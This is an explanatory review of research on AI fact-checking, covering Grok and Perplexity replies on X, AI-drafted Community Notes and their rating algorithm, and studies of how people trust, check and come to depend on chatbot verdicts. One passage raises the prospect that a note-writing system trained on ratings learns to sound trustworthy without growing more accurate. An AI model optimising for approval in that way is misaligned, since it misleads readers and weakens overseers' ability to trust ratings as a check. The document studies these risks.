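When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. In the remaining third, they disagreed less sharply.

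Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The professionals agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so the bots' figures are not accuracy scores and are better compared with 64.0% than with 100%. On that comparison, Grok fell about 10 points short.

The versions of Grok that the researchers used through its developer interface agreed with the professionals more often, and their agreement rates were not significantly below the 64.0%. Versions of Grok therefore differ in reliability, so a good test result for one may not apply to the bot that replies on X.

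Breaking news is a particular worry. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes X users turning to Grok amid a flood of AI-generated footage of fake strikes and recycled war images. Indicator's *Who gets grokked the most* strongly advises against trusting a single Grok answer about fast-moving news or images of conflict, although it suggests Grok may be right more often than wrong over many answers. Indicator's public dashboard shows the median Grok reply for each of the most-queried posts, but a user who asks once can't tell how typical the reply is.

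### When people know which bot replied

People who asked Grok for fact checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. In their second study, He and colleagues found a similar split when people chose between two unnamed chatbots after seeing examples of the news outlets each one used. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

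In a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading an AI bot's fact-check replies made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks have in other studies. This is more encouraging than the result for ChatGPT's early verdicts on headlines, but an average gain doesn't show that people can spot bad replies.

Participants' responses differed by party when they knew that a fact check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Republicans were presumably more receptive to Grok, given who asks it for fact checks.

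Grok's and Perplexity's rates of agreement with professional fact-checkers differed by about 3 points on 100 posts, which is too little to show that either bot is more reliable or to justify treating them so differently. A Democrat who dismisses a reply from Grok but would accept the same reply from Perplexity is responding to something other than accuracy.

He and colleagues found much weaker partisan effects, even though their bots marked left-leaning sources in blue and right-leaning ones in red. In their first study, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the bot's politics matched the participant's, but the match made no difference for false headlines. So a visible slant may not be enough to divide people. Grok's name also brings to mind X's owner, Elon Musk, who has repeatedly said he worked to make Grok "less woke", according to Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative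 AI-Powered Community Notes*.

Republicans' trust in Grok could be useful. Both bots were more likely to rate posts inaccurate if they came from Republican-leaning accounts, so Grok often corrects claims from Republicans' own side. In the experiment described on the LSE USAPP blog, AI fact checks did more than traditional methods to discourage Republicans from sharing false information posted by other Republicans. But the same trust would make Republicans more likely to believe Grok when it is wrong.

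### From a flagged post to a visible note

Community Notes depends on volunteers, called contributors, who write notes and rate them. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to submit finished notes. In February 2026, X added collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and contributors help to revise. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, describe how the process works:

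1. A contributor with a good record of writing helpful notes flags a post.
2. Grok drafts a note using the post, its comments, any images or video, and existing notes. Automatic checks reject drafts that are not in English, contain spam or seem inaccurate.
3. Contributors rate the draft "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and can suggest changes in writing.
4. Once the note has at least five ratings, a scoring program classes it as helpful, not helpful or in need of more ratings. X shows it publicly only if it is classed as helpful.
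5. The system decides whether to write a new version, based on the suggestions and any developments in the story. It replaces unhelpful notes readily and helpful ones rarely. Contributors then rate the new version.

A majority of "helpful" ratings is not enough for a note to appear, because the scoring program looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. In simplified form, it predicts each rating like this:

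**Predicted rating** = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i(rater) is how generous the rater tends to be, and i(note) is the note's helpfulness score. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The program estimates this scale from rating patterns, and it roughly matches political left and right.

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, the baseline is 0.5 and all raters are equally generous. Left-leaning raters are at −1 on the viewpoint scale and right-leaning raters are at +1. If 80 left-leaning raters give a note 1 and 20 right-leaning raters give it 0, 80% of its ratings are favourable. But the program can fit every rating by placing the note at −0.5 on the viewpoint scale, so its helpfulness score is 0. A note that averages 0.9 in each group would score 0.4.

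The program also pulls scores towards zero, which holds back notes with few ratings, as Li and Bakker explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026).

### What contributors' suggestions change

De and colleagues analysed every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026. There were 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

About 40% of the written suggestions challenged a claim, and 21% were about whether the post needed a note. Nearly half contained nothing independently verifiable. Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source and 31% of those about wording or format, but only about 1% of those that expressed a value judgement.

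The final versions had significantly higher helpfulness scores than the first drafts. De and colleagues emphasise the benefit of suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim, which were associated with a rise of 0.085 in the score. But edits to wording or format were associated with almost the same rise, 0.081. A higher score may therefore mean that a note has become more accurate or only that it reads better.

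Some of the improvement may have happened without suggestions. The system is quicker to rewrite notes with poor scores, and a poor score based on a few ratings would tend to rise on a second attempt anyway. The raters also changed between versions, since only 40.9% of those who rated a first version rated the second. Without a comparison group of notes that Grok revised on its own, it is hard to say how much people's suggestions contributed.

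Despite the revisions, X shows very few collaborative notes.

| | Collaborative notes | Other AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as helpful | 1.8% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Median number of raters | 5 | 12 | 23 |

Counting posts instead of versions would raise the figure for collaborative notes to about 3% at most. A shortage of raters probably explains much of why the figure is so low. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a note effectively needs ten ratings to be classed as helpful. The typical collaborative note had five, so it could not have appeared however good it was.

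The collaborative notes that do succeed may still be valuable, because 76.5% of the posts that had one had no other kind of note.

### AI and human writers on the same posts

Li and Bakker built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. A version of Grok searched the web and X for evidence, then GPT-5 mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors.

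A smaller share of the AI's notes was classed as helpful (13.1%, compared with 18.0% of the human notes). But X gives AI writers access to a post only after enough users have flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first and so had longer to collect ratings.

Li and Bakker therefore focused on individual ratings and concluded that the AI's notes did better across the political spectrum. The table gives average ratings implied by one of their models, converted to a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 100 ("helpful").

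| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 75.4 | 84.9 | +9.5 |
| Neutral | 78.5 | 88.3 | +9.8 |
| Right-leaning | 72.6 | 73.8 | +1.2 |

Among right-leaning raters, the AI's advantage was close to zero. Li and Bakker's main model, which treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, implies that raters far enough to the right preferred the human notes. The choice of sources may be one reason. The AI cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes several times as often as people did, while people more often cited posts on X. He and colleagues note that conservatives tend to distrust sites like Snopes.

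The AI notes' overall advantage was also modest when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. Raters scored the two notes equally in 71.0% of these comparisons, the AI note higher in 15.8%, and the human note higher in 13.2%.

Contributors can add tags to explain their ratings. They credited the AI's notes with good sources more often than the human ones (58.2% vs 51.2%), and the websites the AI cited also scored slightly higher in independent ratings. When contributors found fault with a note, they were less likely to call the AI's notes biased or argumentative. But they called the two kinds of note incorrect about equally often (24.0% for the AI and 22.6% for people). So the AI's better ratings seem to reflect its sources and neutral tone, with no sign that contributors found its notes more accurate.

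The AI was worse than human writers at judging when a post didn't need a note. Contributors who found fault with its notes tagged 36.6% as unnecessary, compared with 25.7% of the human notes, often because the AI had treated a joke or opinion as a factual claim.

### How AI came to write half the notes

AI systems wrote about 11% of the notes classed as helpful in December 2025 and about 18% in early January, according to Indicator. In June 2026, one system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of them, Miller and colleagues report. SpaceXAI runs this system, which drafts notes with Grok.

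The Community Writer relies heavily on past ratings. One component predicts which posts will get a helpful note, others reject drafts that seem likely to fail, and another deletes notes that attract poor ratings. X also lets AI writers with better records submit more notes, up to 500 a day. This makes good use of contributors' time, and the Community Writer produced its 52% of helpful notes using only 22% of all ratings.

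A system that learns to earn good ratings will adopt whatever contributors reward. If they reward familiar sources and a neutral tone as well as accuracy, it could become better at sounding trustworthy without becoming more accurate. A "helpful" rating would then be a weaker sign that a note is right. Miller and colleagues measure success mainly by ratings, which would not reveal this problem.

They describe the AI's notes as an addition to human ones. In September 2026, X displayed 86% more new helpful notes a day than just before it admitted AI writers a year earlier. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them, all other writers combined produced about 89% of the earlier daily total (0.48 × 1.86 = 0.89). That suggests people were writing at least a tenth fewer helpful notes than before.

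Grok's replies may also have drawn people away from Community Notes. According to Indicator, a working paper by Zhou and Hou found that the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below their projected trends in the three months after Grok arrived on X. The projection was based on only three earlier months, and other changes on X could have contributed. A decline in human ratings would matter more than a decline in human-written notes, because the ratings distinguish a displayed note from an unchecked AI answer.

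### A bot's name and a record of ratings

Grok now writes both public replies and many of the notes. Miller and colleagues state that X labels notes from AI writers on the form contributors use to rate them and on the note's own page. Someone who sees only the note under a post may not realise that AI wrote it. A Democrat who would dismiss a reply from Grok might therefore accept a note that Grok drafted.

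That would not necessarily be inconsistent, because the note, unlike the reply, has passed a test in which people with different politics could object. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% were entirely accurate, but those notes were written before AI writers joined. The ratings are less useful for catching mistakes that people on both sides share or cannot check.

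In the spring of 2025, Bobek and colleagues found a displayed Community Note on only 2.2% of the posts that users had asked Grok to verify. Helpful notes typically took 21 hours to appear, and in 85.7% of cases someone had already consulted Grok by then. A post without a note isn't necessarily true. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, so many never had a realistic chance of appearing.

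Grok and Community Notes were largely separate in 2025, when posts that attracted more questions to Grok were no more likely to get a helpful note. X has since connected them, and users asking "@grok is this true?" under a post now helps determine which posts X offers to AI note writers. In July 2026, Musk announced that X would message users about updates to Community Notes, though Hutchinson (2026) observes in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* that X already seemed to do this.

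Researchers can use X's records to see who asks for checks, how contributors rate notes and what happens to posts afterwards. Miller and colleagues cite studies finding that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and that notes roughly doubled the odds that an author would delete a misleading post. But these figures don't show whether people reject wrong notes. A wrong note on a true post could also discourage sharing, and someone who still believes a post might not share it for fear of embarrassment.

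Comparing what happens after accurate and inaccurate notes would help, but researchers would first need to identify enough inaccurate ones. Bobek and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of Grok's replies or users' trust in them. The best evidence on how people respond to wrong verdicts from a recent chatbot therefore comes from experiments such as those by He and colleagues.

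## Trust over repeated use

Someone who asks Grok about posts every day has months to learn how reliable it is. Participants in most of the experiments covered so far had less than an hour, and many never found out whether a verdict was right. Longer use could teach people when to trust a tool, but it could also leave them worse at judging claims without it.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 American and British adults for four weeks. Participants judged whether headlines paired with images were real news or AI-generated fakes. They did this in three sessions, at the start and after two and four weeks. Each session had three parts:

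- judging two real and two fake pairs alone
- discussing the same pairs with a chatbot, for up to nine exchanges each, and judging them again
- judging four new pairs without the chatbot

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o. It could examine the image and search Google for the headline, and it was instructed to persuade people whose first answer was wrong.

People in the MIT Media Lab study were 21.3 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot's help, according to the paper, averaged over three sessions with gains of 22.4, 15.3 and 26.1 points. They corrected 81% of their wrong first answers and kept 99% of their right ones, which implies that accuracy rose from about 73% to 94%, a relative increase of about 29%. A university news story describes them as "21 percent more accurate", which could be read as a relative increase.

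This gain came from an unusually reliable chatbot. The researchers first tested it on 55 pairs and removed the six it got wrong, so people who agreed with it were almost always right. The study therefore can't show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

### The fall in unaided accuracy

The table shows how unaided accuracy changed between the first session and the last. The margins in the last three rows are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

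| Judgements made without the chatbot | Change (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before using it that day | −6.8 | −15.3 to +1.7 |
| New pairs, after using it that day | −15.3 | −24 to −7 |
| New pairs, fakes only | −26 | −37 to −15 |
| New pairs, real news only | −3 | −15 to +9 |

The researchers measured the 15-point decline in accuracy from the end of the first session, when people had already used the chatbot once, to the end of the last. The news story wrongly describes it as a fall from before the study started. Accuracy at the start of the sessions fell by less than half as much, and that fall was not statistically significant.

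Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue at least partly caused the steeper decline after using the chatbot. But the two declines differ by only 8.5 points, with a margin of error of about 12, so the difference could be due to chance.

The study also had no control group doing the same task without a chatbot, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants may have been bored by their third 40-minute session. The fakes in that session may also have been harder to spot, since the researchers spread their 49 pairs over the three sessions. They adjusted for differences between people but not between pairs.

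Nearly all of the decline was on fakes. People probably became worse at telling these fakes from real news, whatever the cause, because they did no better on the real pairs. If they had just become more willing to call everything real, they should have improved on those pairs, unless they were already getting almost all of them right.

*Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), the same team's earlier experiment with 80 people, found no decline. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% when participants used a chatbot, then returned to 60% on new pairs without it. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that people did not learn to spot fakes from these conversations, but much weaker evidence that the conversations made them worse at it.

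### Checking the checker with other tools

Participants in the MIT study discussed each item with a single chatbot. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, August 2026) reports what people do when they can check the same claim in several ways. The FYI sessions lasted only about an hour each, so they show how trust changes from one claim to the next, not over weeks.

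The 22 participants all had university degrees, and most regularly used generative AI. They read an article about the film industry with a browser extension that provided four tools and the article's underlying data on 1,724 films. Auto Check wrote and ran code to test a claim, then showed a verdict with a confidence figure, a chart and its reasoning. AI Chat answered questions. The other two tools, a sortable table and a chart builder, used no AI.

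For 12 of the 22 participants, trust grew when the tools agreed and fell when their results were inconsistent. One participant lost confidence after Auto Check and AI Chat calculated different correlations from the same data. Another stopped using Auto Check for the rest of the session after it got an early verdict wrong. Six participants trusted the AI more when they could see its reasoning, such as the steps of a check or the code behind a figure. These counts come from interviews and think-aloud comments, and the study had no comparison group that used the tools with the reasoning hidden.

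The researchers planted six claims in the article so they could compare the verdicts with their own labels. The table counts each time a participant judged one of these claims and had an Auto Check verdict on it.

| Researchers' label | Judgements | Auto Check agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Unverifiable | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 79 | 56 (71%) | 60 (76%) |

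Trust in Auto Check was well placed for claims that the data could settle. But the tool also marked most of the misleading claims as verified, so its "verified" verdicts were right only about 70% of the time. Participants were only slightly more accurate than the tool. Their confidence averaged 6.35 out of 7 across all the claims they judged, which looks too high given that they agreed with the researchers on about three-quarters of the planted claims.

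Most of the mistakes concerned the claim that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling, which was based on dramas having the highest average audience rating. Dramas did have the highest average, so a chart of average ratings would have confirmed it, and someone who checked the code would have found no errors. Neither check would have shown that the conclusion didn't follow. In this case, visible reasoning and agreement between the tools could both have raised trust in a wrong verdict.

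Agreement between tools is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two tools each judge claims as true or false and are right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of claims and both are wrong on 4%, so a shared verdict is right 94% of the time. If the second tool always repeats the first, a shared verdict is still right only 80% of the time. Auto Check and AI Chat both ran on GPT-4.1, so their agreement was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. A chart that people built themselves was a more independent check, and in 55 cases they opened the chart builder after Auto Check had finished.

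Disagreement between tools is also useful, because if they give different correlations for the same question, at least one is wrong. But it doesn't show which one is wrong or whether the error is large enough to change the verdict.

### Learning from right and wrong verdicts

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes repeated use as a cycle. A person makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and may change their mind, then learns whether the advice was right and adjusts their trust.

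Errors should usually change trust more than successes do. The user in the earlier example knows that a tool is right either 90% or 70% of the time and at first thinks both equally likely. One correct verdict raises the chance that the tool is the 90% one from 50% to only 56%, because the better tool is only slightly more likely to be right. If the first verdict is wrong instead, the chance falls to 25%, because the worse tool is wrong three times as often. The tool would then have to be right five times in a row to bring the chance back above 50%.

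The person who gave up on Auto Check never saw whether it would improve. Users who abandon a tool too early get no more evidence about it, whereas those who trust it too much can still find its mistakes as they use it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites research in which obvious errors sharply reduced trust and later corrections partly restored it, but that can happen only if people keep using the tool.

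People also need to learn which verdicts were errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by having students answer reasoning questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. In the third experiment, 420 students each answered five questions, either discussing them with an AI adviser or receiving one-line hints from it. On the first four, the adviser either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. Half the students learned the right answer after each question. On the fifth, the adviser always argued against a correct answer that students had been, on average, 95% sure of.

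The table shows how often it talked students out of that answer in conversation.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Students told the right answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied much less on the adviser that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong adviser as wrong more often than the always-right one, but followed both about equally on the last question. The trust questionnaires also differed from what people did.

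Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and falls with evidence of error, rather than growing as an adviser proves reliable. Their first two experiments support this. The third fits less well, because students were much more likely to follow a previously accurate adviser if they had learned of its accuracy. Their trust was reasonable given the adviser's record, but it also made them easier to mislead when the adviser was wrong. Feedback on a tool's overall record can improve average trust without helping users spot the cases where the tool is wrong.

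The participants were psychology students answering questions with known answers, and the researchers had told the AI which side to argue. Even so, the conditions without feedback resemble ordinary fact-checking in that people usually ask a tool about things they don't know, so they can't judge its answers themselves. The truth about breaking news may emerge days later, after they have forgotten the verdict, and some political claims are never clearly resolved. The feedback people do get may also be unrepresentative, since others are more likely to point out an embarrassing mistake than to confirm a routine correct answer.

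Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people had little feedback on a model's performance, they relied on it partly according to how often it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. This changed once they saw figures for its overall performance. Such agreement is useful evidence of a model's accuracy only if people's confident opinions are usually right.

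Participants in Nguyen-Truong and colleagues' study had a better way to judge the verdicts, because they could immediately test many of them against the data. But this depended on skill. One participant found building charts too much effort and relied on AI tools instead. The researchers observed that people in this position had to depend on tools they trusted less.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) found that, for questions with an objectively right answer, people who gave a system corrections trusted it less and thought it less accurate, even when the corrections had improved it. Perhaps people remember the mistakes they corrected better than the improvement that followed.

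### Trusting well and losing the skill

A person can judge a tool's reliability correctly and still become worse at noticing its errors. Suppose a tool is right on 95 claims out of 100, and its user knows this. At first the user catches half of the five mistakes and accepts 2.5 wrong verdicts on average. After a year of rarely checking, the user catches only one mistake in five and accepts four. The user's estimate of the tool's reliability is still correct, so a trust questionnaire would not detect the decline. The lost skill would matter much more if the tool's accuracy fell to 60 claims out of 100 during a run of breaking news, because the user would accept 32 wrong verdicts instead of the 20 they would have accepted at their original catch rate.

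Researchers have seldom measured this kind of loss. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last one session, and that the longer ones it reviews track whether people rely on AI appropriately but not whether they can still reason without it.

In the MIT study, the share of participants' messages containing phrases of agreement with the chatbot rose from 21% to 28.5% over four weeks. Rani and colleagues regard this as a sign of growing reliance, possibly too much. But the chatbot was almost always right about the items participants discussed, so agreeing with it more often was good calibration. The possible harm was to people's own ability to spot fakes, which the study measured separately by testing them without the chatbot. That ability seems likely to help people notice a chatbot's errors,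 but nobody tested whether it does.

People may also not notice that they have stopped improving. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as "progressive learners", who began sceptical of the chatbot and later felt it had taught them to identify false information. The paper describes them as getting worse while believing they were improving, but it reports the decline only for the whole sample, so the 18 may have done better or worse than average. It doesn't mention telling participants how they had done on the unaided items, so they had little chance to correct a false impression.

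MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* suggests that chatbots could protect people's skills by asking questions instead of giving answers, and links focused questions to better unaided performance afterwards. For fakes, the correlation between guiding questions and later unaided accuracy was 0.29, and only just significant (p = 0.047) in an analysis that covered many conversational strategies. The correlation with accuracy *before* each conversation was stronger, at 0.46. That could reflect learning from earlier sessions, but people who were already good at spotting fakes may also have drawn more questions from the chatbot. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that gives answers. People also tended to do slightly worse with the chatbot's help when it asked guiding questions, though this correlation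 was weak.

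## What the cases have in common and why their results differ

The two tables below compare the seven main cases. The first covers what the researchers varied and measured, and the second covers what they found. "Not measured" includes results that the researchers may have collected but did not report.

| Case | What varied | Participants | Wrong verdicts | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues | ChatGPT's opinion or none | 2,159 Americans | 10%, plus 38% "unsure" | Belief and willingness to share |
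| Liao and colleagues | AI or human checker, and the reason given | 291 Americans | Not measured | Trust |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Verdict alone, with highlights or with a rationale | 406 crowdworkers, 27 journalists | 25% | Accuracy and movement towards the tool's rating |
| Si and colleagues | Rationale, Wikipedia passages, both or neither | 80 crowdworkers | 22% | Accuracy |
| Warren and colleagues | Explanation of the verdict, of the certainty score or neither | 208 crowdworkers | 50% | Acceptance |
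| Renault and colleagues | Grok or Perplexity, named or unnamed | 1,592 Americans | Not measured | Belief |
| Rani and colleagues | Judging with or without a chatbot | 67 American and British adults | Almost none | Accuracy |

| Case | Trust in the tool | Response to right verdicts | Response to wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues | Not measured | Belief in true headlines up 5 points, no clear change for false ones | Belief in true headlines down 12 points |
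| Liao and colleagues | About equal for AI and human | Not measured | Not measured |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Higher with highlights or rationales | Not measured for each version | Not measured for each version |
| Si and colleagues | Not measured | 87% agreed after a rationale, 61% without one | 65% agreed after a rationale, 51% without one |
| Warren and colleagues | No significant difference | 71–76% accepted, no significant difference | 32–39% accepted, no significant difference |
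| Renault and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured separately | Not measured separately |
| Rani and colleagues | Not measured | People corrected 81% of their wrong first answers | Not measured |

Only two studies, one by Si and colleagues and one by Warren and colleagues, report how often people accepted right and wrong verdicts with each version of the tool. Much of what the cases seem to show about calibration therefore depends on two experiments with fewer than 300 people combined.

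### Three patterns

Explanations tend to please people more than they help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Two of the seven cases can test this. Crowdworkers trusted Schmitt and colleagues' dashboard more when it included explanations, but no reported test shows that the crowdworkers became more accurate. Warren and colleagues found that people considered explanations helpful, yet the gap between their acceptance of right and wrong verdicts hardly changed. Seo and colleagues' bar charts were an exception because they lowered trust, but the scores they showed were arbitrary.

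Warren and colleagues also asked people after each claim to rate how useful the explanation had been, from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 5.30 when the verdict was right and 4.56 when it was wrong, so people had noticed some difference. But the gap was largest (0.92 points) in the group whose explanation only repeated the verdict and the certainty score. It was 0.71 with explanations of the verdict and 0.60 with explanations of the certainty score. People may have worked out from the documents whether the verdict was right, then rated the explanation accordingly.

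People also rejected wrong verdicts more often than right ones in the studies by Si and colleagues, Warren and colleagues, and Schmitt and colleagues. Some of the difference would exist without any tool, because claims that a tool gets right are often easier for people too. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the claim gave the same verdict as ChatGPT 10 percentage points more often when it was right. The gap was 22 points among people who read its rationale and 33 among people who read the Wikipedia passages instead.

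People don't always resist wrong verdicts. In DeVerna and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's wrong "false" verdicts clearly lowered belief in true headlines, while its correct "false" verdicts had no clear effect on belief in false ones. In He and colleagues' experiments with a newer chatbot, "false" verdicts also reduced trust slightly more for true headlines than for false ones. People seem to resist wrong verdicts mainly when they can compare the verdict with something, such as a document, their own knowledge or a contradiction in the rationale.

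Trust scores and acceptance can also change independently, although the table offers little evidence for this. Only Warren and colleagues report both for each version, and they found no significant change in either. Better evidence comes from other tasks, such as the hotel review experiment, where highlights led more people to switch from a wrong answer to right advice while average trust stayed the same.

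*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people who trusted an AI system more agreed with it more often and were more likely to give up a wrong answer for its right one. But they were also less likely to keep a right answer when its advice was wrong. Trust scores therefore predicted how willing people were to accept advice, whether it was good or bad. A rise in both trust and acceptance would not show whether calibration had improved.

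### Evidence at hand

In Si and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 65% of wrong verdicts after reading ChatGPT's rationales, compared with only 36% in Warren and colleagues' experiment, where everyone could open the underlying documents. Access to the documents probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because rationales also affected people in Si and colleagues' experiment who could see the evidence. Those who saw both the passages of evidence and a rationale accepted 57% of wrong verdicts, compared with 46% for those who saw only the passages.

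The evidence was easier to use in the later experiment, where Warren and colleagues provided two short excerpts per claim, and these contradicted every wrong verdict. Si and colleagues provided ten passages that a search program had picked.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but overreliance persisted. Some people checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. Others agreed with the chatbot while still unsure, and a warmer conversational style encouraged this. Counting clicks on a source or a verification button can therefore overstate how much checking takes place.

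### How visible the errors were, and how frequent

Some errors in these experiments were much easier to notice than others. Schmitt and colleagues deliberately placed their tool's mistakes on clear-cut stories. In Si and colleagues' experiment, some of ChatGPT's rationales contradicted their own verdicts, but the one about Joe Torre's ranking contained no such clue. Rani and colleagues removed nearly all errors in advance.

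An explanation can make an error more visible. One of Warren and colleagues' participants wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." But this works only for errors that show up in the explanation, and the error about serious storytelling in Nguyen-Truong and colleagues' study did not.

The share of wrong verdicts can change which feature looks best even if people's behavior stays the same. The table below applies the rates from Si and colleagues' experiment to hypothetical tools of different reliability, assuming that people would respond to each verdict as the participants did.

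| Share of verdicts that are right | Accuracy with claim only | Accuracy with passages | Accuracy with rationale | Accuracy if people accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 67% | 61% | 50% |
| 80% | 59% | 74% | 77% | 80% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% | 82% | 90% |

The passages do better than the rationale when the tool is wrong 50% of the time, the two tie at about 30%, and the rationale does better at 20%. An experiment with the error rate that Warren and colleagues used would therefore favour passages, and one with a reliable modern chatbot would favour rationales, but neither result would show which feature is better at exposing mistakes.

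Participants in most of these experiments were not told whether the tool's verdicts were correct, and Jones and colleagues found that an adviser's track record made little difference to people who never learned the right answers. In practice, people may respond differently once they notice that a tool is often wrong.

### Who wrote the reasons and who read them

Schmitt and colleagues took their rationales from human work, while Si and colleagues took theirs from ChatGPT. No case compared human and machine rationales for the same verdicts, so it is unclear whether this difference explains why the dashboard's users did better. DeVerna and colleagues came closest to such a comparison, but their human fact checks also differed from ChatGPT's replies in accuracy and wording.

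Some evidence suggests that having a person write the explanation doesn't protect readers from the AI's mistakes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) note in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that in earlier research, even explanations written by people seemed to increase reliance on both right and wrong AI predictions. Who wrote the explanation probably matters less than whether it argues for the verdict when the verdict is wrong. ChatGPT's explanations usually did, and so did those that Warren and colleagues used.

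Researchers' editing and selection also make it harder to separate human writing from machine writing. Warren and colleagues made small changes to their model's explanations to keep their length and structure consistent, and added information the model had left out. Danry and colleagues showed only the best of their model's explanations. The unedited or rejected explanations might have been less persuasive, but also harder to check.

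The apparent difference between experts and lay people comes mainly from 27 journalists, who gained almost nothing from Schmitt and colleagues' dashboard but were already more accurate than it was. A fair comparison would give journalists claims that are as hard for them as these were for crowdworkers.

Expertise may also change how much people use a tool. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues report that participants who worked professionally with AI or data limited their use of AI to keep control of the analysis. Of all 22 participants, 13 let the AI make an initial assessment and then decided for themselves. This protects against errors only if people make a separate check before deciding.

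### Believing a claim or accepting a verdict

The results differ partly because researchers measured success differently. DeVerna and colleagues measured belief in headlines, so a correct "false" verdict had no effect if a person already disbelieved the headline. A study of acceptance would count that person as agreeing with a correct verdict. The same response could therefore make the tool look useless in one study and successful in the other.

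People can also believe a verdict without accepting it. Someone who chose "Do more research" in Warren and colleagues' experiment may have believed the tool's verdict but wanted another source before publishing. That choice lowers the acceptance rate, although a study of belief might record a large effect. The 36% acceptance rate for wrong verdicts therefore cannot be compared directly with the 65% for ChatGPT's rationales, where people had to choose between true and false.

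Belief studies also miss what people do about a verdict they doubt. A person may give a middling belief rating because they found the tool unconvincing, plan to check elsewhere, or don't care. Only the first reason reveals much about trust in the tool.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Whether people could check the verdict explains several of these differences. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer.

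Their main example is a maze. If an AI system reports only that there is a way through, the user has to solve the maze to check the answer. If the system also draws the path, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze.

Highlighting can work the same way, depending on the question. Readers can confirm that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm from one highlighted sentence in a trusted source, but they can't tell whether a film review is positive from highlighted praise alone, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

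Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier research and ask whether people using AI explanations did better than either people or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. They did in all five results where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They did not in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three, people also achieved complementary performance with just the AI's answers and confidence scores. This close match calls for some caution because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing the results.

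They also explain why seeing an AI's reasoning rarely exposes its mistakes. The AI may give a believable reason for a wrong answer, as with Joe Torre's ranking. It may also support a correct answer with a bad reason, which could lead a careful reader to reject the answer. The invented citations in Just Facts' test create this risk.

Some checks can also settle a question in only one direction. A path that crosses a wall doesn't show that the maze has no solution. Similarly, an official list that ranks Torre fifth disproves the claim that he is third, but a search that finds no report of an event doesn't prove that the event never happened. Fact-checking tools often have to judge whether an event happened when they can find no report of it, and no document they could show would settle the question.

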